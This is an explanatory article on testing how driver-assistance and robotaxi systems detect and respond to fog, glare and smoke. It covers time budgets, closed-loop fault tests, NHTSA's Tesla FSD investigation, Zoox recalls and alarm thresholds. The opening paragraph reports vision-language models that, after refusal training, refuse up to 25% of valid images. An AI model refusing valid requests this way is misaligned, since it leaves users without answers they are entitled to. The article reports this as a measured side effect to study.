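Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models, including Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. At first, the models invented answers for 45–88% of blank or wrong images. The researchers then paired each training question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the models to refuse to answer for the last three. The rate of invented answers fell to 3–18%. None of the remaining errors involved blank images, and most involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Some of these mismatches are hard to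 judge. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

The training also made the models refuse some valid images. For one model, the share of valid images refused ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs that differed only in their random starting values. A developer who measured false refusals on one run could release another that refuses valid images about seven times as often.

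## Testing the warning and the fallback

A correct alarm does not help if it comes a second before the car hits someone, so the makers of the example car have to measure the total time from the first sign of fog until the car is safely under control. They also need to know what problems a false alarm causes and how the car behaves once the fog clears.

### The time budget at 50 km/h

In each test run, the makers record when the condition becomes visible, when the system recognises it, when the driver receives an alert, when control changes and when the car reaches a safe state. Control changes when the driver brakes or steers, since a hand resting on the wheel does nothing to slow the car. With invented times, the budget is:

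| Interval | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Condition visible to condition recognised | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| Recognised to driver alerted | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| Alerted to driver braking | 2.5 s | 35 m |
| Braking to standstill, at 5 m/s² | 2.8 s | 19 m |
| Total | 7.3 s | 82 m |

The car covers 62.5 m before anyone brakes. A driver who relies on the alert is safe only if the danger is more than about 82 m ahead when the condition first becomes visible. The car hits a pedestrian standing 75 m ahead at about 30 km/h, and one standing 60 m ahead at the full 50 km/h.

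The vehicle travels farthest during the driver's takeover, which is also the interval the makers control least. If one driver in 20 needs 6 s instead of 2.5 s, the distance for that driver is about 130 m. Halving the recognition time would save 10 m, and halving the delay before the alert would save less than 4 m.

The makers can reduce the distance further by having the car slow down without waiting for the driver. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment it recognises the fog, its speed will have fallen to 28 km/h when the driver takes over after 3 s, and the total distance will be 60 m instead of 82 m. The car can only start slowing once it has recognised the fog, so the benefit of early recognition is greater than the 21 m it saves directly.

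The reduced mode helps for the same reason. The same sequence of delays and full braking takes 44 m at 30 km/h, well within the 75 m of visibility at which the car withdraws, but 82 m at 50 km/h. Fog that thickens gradually gives the car time to slow to 30 km/h first, but a dense bank just after a bend may not, so the makers have to test both.

### Introducing faults while the car is driving

Recorded video cannot show whether a warning would have prevented a crash, because nothing the system does can change the recorded car's speed. Developers need a closed-loop test, in which the system controls a real or simulated car and its actions change what the sensors receive next. At a chosen moment, they introduce a fault or a change in conditions, such as a frozen camera image, mud over a quarter of the lens or a sudden fall in visibility.

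Tests should vary the timing of the fault as well as the fault itself. A camera freeze that might do no harm on an empty straight could be fatal just before a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The makers could start the fog when a pedestrian is 120, 100, 80, 60 and 40 m ahead, and find the distance at which the car no longer stops in time. If that happens at 100 m instead of the predicted 82 m, at least one interval is longer than they assumed, and they can identify it from the recorded times.

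Where testers introduce the fault determines what they test. Adding fog to the simulated camera image tests every step, including whether the system recognizes the low visibility. Forcing the low-visibility alarm tests only the steps after it, which helps testers tell whether a delay comes from the monitor or the fallback. If the car has radar, the simulator must also apply the condition's effect on radar at the same moment. Otherwise, the radar may work better in the test than it would on the road.

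The makers should judge the total time in each run, not just the average of each interval. Suppose recognition is slow in 5 of 100 runs and takeover is slow in another 5 of 100. If the delays were independent, both would occur in about one run in 400. But dense fog or low sun may slow the camera and the driver at the same time, and then both delays could fall in the same five runs.

Takeover times have to be measured on people who do not know when the fault will occur, not on professional test drivers who expect the alarm. After the first fault, participants expect another, so each person provides only about one realistic measurement. If 59 participants all take over in time, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar drivers would be late.

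### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

US regulators are examining this chain in cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case on 17 October, describes the problem as a failure of engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars and began with four crash reports. The agency, as quoted by Electrek, linked the crashes to conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

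By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, describes the alleged problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla had introduced its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

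NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It is unclear from this wording how many crashes involved each fault. They need different repairs, since a faster alert cannot help if the system never recognises a condition such as glare. In additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

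According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. NHTSA also reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency was examining whether six more crashes were related, according to Just Auto.

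NHTSA says the data "raise concerns", but it has not found that the cars have a defect. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's suggestion that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they had to intervene, is still a hypothesis.

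Tesla has publicly defended its camera-only approach. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. Even if the claim is right, it does not cover fog or dust.

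On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked whether Tesla's public statements were accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that the system can operate in all conditions. It also requested everything related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Readers cannot tell from the title alone what Tesla's engineers had concluded.

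Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis and reported no resulting recall.

### The measurements NHTSA requested

Requests 7 and 8 of the July letter are close to a test plan for the example car:

| NHTSA's request | Use for the example car |
|---|---|
| Time from an obscurity coming into view to its recognition | Tests the 1.5 s in the budget |
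| Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Shows whether the system hesitates after noticing the fog |
| Time from first detection to any driver alert | Tests the 0.5 s in the budget |
| Time from alert to disengagement | Shows whether the driver has time to take over |
| Braking, steering or deceleration at or before disengagement | Shows how much speed the car loses without the driver |
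| Maximum distances for detection and classification, and accuracy of relative speed, each in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Compares what the sensors can do with the distance the car needs |

Tests should measure the time from alert to disengagement and check it against a required minimum. If the system switches off 1 s after the alert and the driver needs 2.5 s to take over, nobody controls the car for 1.5 s. At 50 km/h, it travels 21 m in that time.

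Detection distance is the distance at which the system notices an object, and classification distance is the distance at which it identifies what the object is. A car may need to brake before it can tell whether an obstacle is a person or a box. NHTSA also asked for the severity of each condition, such as visibility range or fog density, because a detection distance "in fog" is hard to interpret without it. In Request 7, NHTSA also asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The makers of the example car should keep a list of these conditions and test each one with the driver as the only safeguard.

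Requests 7 and 8 don't cover the driver's reaction time, although it accounts for the most distance in the example. Elsewhere in the letter, NHTSA asks for research on reaction times and, for each crash, the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. In the example, a driver alerted less than 2.5 s before impact would not have time to start braking.

A system that watches the driver could shorten this interval by keeping her attentive, but the condition that impairs the road camera may impair this system too. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the company's camera-based attention monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. A driver facing a low sun has good reason to wear sunglasses. Tesla has since begun to release version 15 of FSD. According to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, this version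 is expected to make the monitoring available to more drivers in hats and sunglasses, but makes it less strict in the faster driving profiles. The makers of any such system would have to repeat their takeover tests after a change like this.

### A robotaxi in heavy smoke

Cars run by Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, have no driver to alert, so they have to recognise and respond to dangerous conditions themselves. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones closed off the area, Quartz (2026) reports. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under remote guidance, and responders placed cones across two of the three lanes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

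Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. The recall covered 105 vehicles running software that Zoox had released since 23 April. The company said its update enhanced an existing ability to detect smoke, and that the event was the only one of its kind in the company's history. One event is not enough to estimate a reliable failure rate, but other carmakers can use it as a specific test.

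That test should include both the smoke and the people or equipment it hides. A car that stops for smoke on an empty track could still drive into a fire scene. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told driverless-car companies that the agency had recorded several cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. A stopped car should not count as being in a safe state if it is among fire hoses or blocking an ambulance. The makers should therefore record where the car stops, who can still get past it, and how long remote staff take to move it.

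### When the response causes the danger

A car can also react to a condition that is not there. NHTSA investigated unnecessary hard braking by Zoox vehicles and closed the case after a recall. Zoox had released new software to all affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, and according to NHTSA, the company's data showed that the update had resolved the hard-braking incidents.

Two fatal crashes show how dangerous a stationary car can be. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, relays Electrek's reports that two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025. On the evening of 6 October, a lorry pushed a Model 3 into another lorry on the I-4 in Florida. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit a Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla told the regulator that driver assistance was verified as engaged in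 both cars and that their speed was zero.

Tesla redacted the crash descriptions, software versions and operating-area fields as confidential business information, so the public records do not establish whether the system stopped because of a false detection, because the driver did not respond or for some other reason. The records are evidence that stopping in a live lane is dangerous, but not that perception failed.

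Even a correct response to fog can create this danger. Suppose a lorry follows the example car at 80 km/h in 60 m of visibility. If its driver takes 1 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs about 72 m to stop, so it will hit a car stopped in the lane. If the car is still moving at 30 km/h, the lorry only has to slow to that speed, which closes the gap by about 33 m and avoids a collision. Continuing slowly is safer here as long as the car or its driver can still detect what lies ahead. Closed-loop tests of the fallback need traffic behind the car, because tests on an empty track can't reveal rear-end collisions.

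### Choosing an alarm threshold

The makers can derive a first threshold from the costs of both errors. Let p be the probability that perception has become unreliable, C_m the cost of failing to respond when it has, and C_f the cost of responding when it has not. Responding is cheaper on average if

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f, or p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

Suppose failing to respond when a response is needed carries a penalty of 1,000, an unnecessary alert a penalty of 1, and an unnecessary stop in a live lane a penalty of 250. If p is the probability that a response is needed, the car should alert the driver whenever p exceeds about 0.1% but stop only when p exceeds 20%. Each response therefore needs its own threshold, and the probabilities have to be calibrated in the conditions where the car will use them.

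This formula treats each alarm separately, but people who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or ignore the alarms altogether. To include this effect, suppose the car meets 50 episodes of dangerously low visibility in 10,000 hours, and the makers compare three settings:

| Setting | Episodes without an alarm | False alarms | Real alarms that drivers act on in time | Episodes that end without a timely response |
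|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 2,000 | 60% | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 400 | 90% | 9 |
| Insensitive | 15 | 50 | 95% | 17 |

If drivers acted on every alarm, the sensitive setting would have the lowest total cost, at 1 × 1,000 + 2,000 × 1 = 3,000 units, compared with 4,400 for the middle setting. But with the response rates in the table, the sensitive setting leaves the most episodes without a timely response, even though it misses the fewest, so its total cost is about 22,600 units, compared with about 9,000 for the middle setting.

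The ranking depends on the response rates, which are the hardest figures to get. A one-hour simulator session cannot show how drivers behave after months of false alarms. The makers would need records from long-term use, including how soon drivers act after each alert and how often they switch the function off.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla cover the same trade-off. The agency asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and correct silences, and about any loss of detection caused by efforts to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may find a quieter alert less annoying but take longer to notice it. Manufacturers have to measure takeover times with both versions to find out which effect is larger.

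### Recovery and repeated switching

The car also has to return to normal operation at the right time. It slows at a reading of 110 m to allow for the 10 m error in its visibility estimate. If it sped up again at the same reading, it could switch back and forth in unchanging fog, because at a true visibility of 110 m its readings would range from 100 to 120 m. It therefore has to return to normal at a reading more than 20 m higher than the one for slowing, such as 135 m.

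A higher threshold alone is not enough in patchy fog. Suppose patches 150 m long alternate with 60 m of clear air. If the car needs only 1 s of clear readings before accelerating at 1.5 m/s², it is back at 50 km/h before the next patch. If it then takes 1.5 s to recognise that patch and slows gently, it covers 52 m, about a third of the patch, before it is back down to 30 km/h. If it needs 10 s of clear readings, it stays at 30 km/h throughout, because it crosses each gap in about 7 s.

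A much longer wait would keep the car slow on clear roads and might encourage drivers to override it. Four closed-loop tests would show whether the makers have found a reasonable balance:

1. Hold visibility steady at several values near the limit and count the mode changes. There should be at most one.
2. Drive through fog patches of different lengths and measure how far the car travels in fog above its permitted speed.
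3. Clear a dirty lens for a few seconds, then obscure it again. The car should not treat the brief improvement as a repair.
4. Make the driver take over, clear the fault and offer automated driving again. Ask the driver at unannounced moments who is steering, because several changes in quick succession may leave her unsure.

Testers also need to check that a stopped car moves off only when it is safe. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes a rare fault in which a stationary or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start driving again. The makers of the example car can place a dummy on the ground at several positions around the stopped car, including some outside the cameras' view, then clear the fault that caused the stop. The car passes only if it stays still until the dummy is out of danger, even when every sensor reports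 that it is working again.
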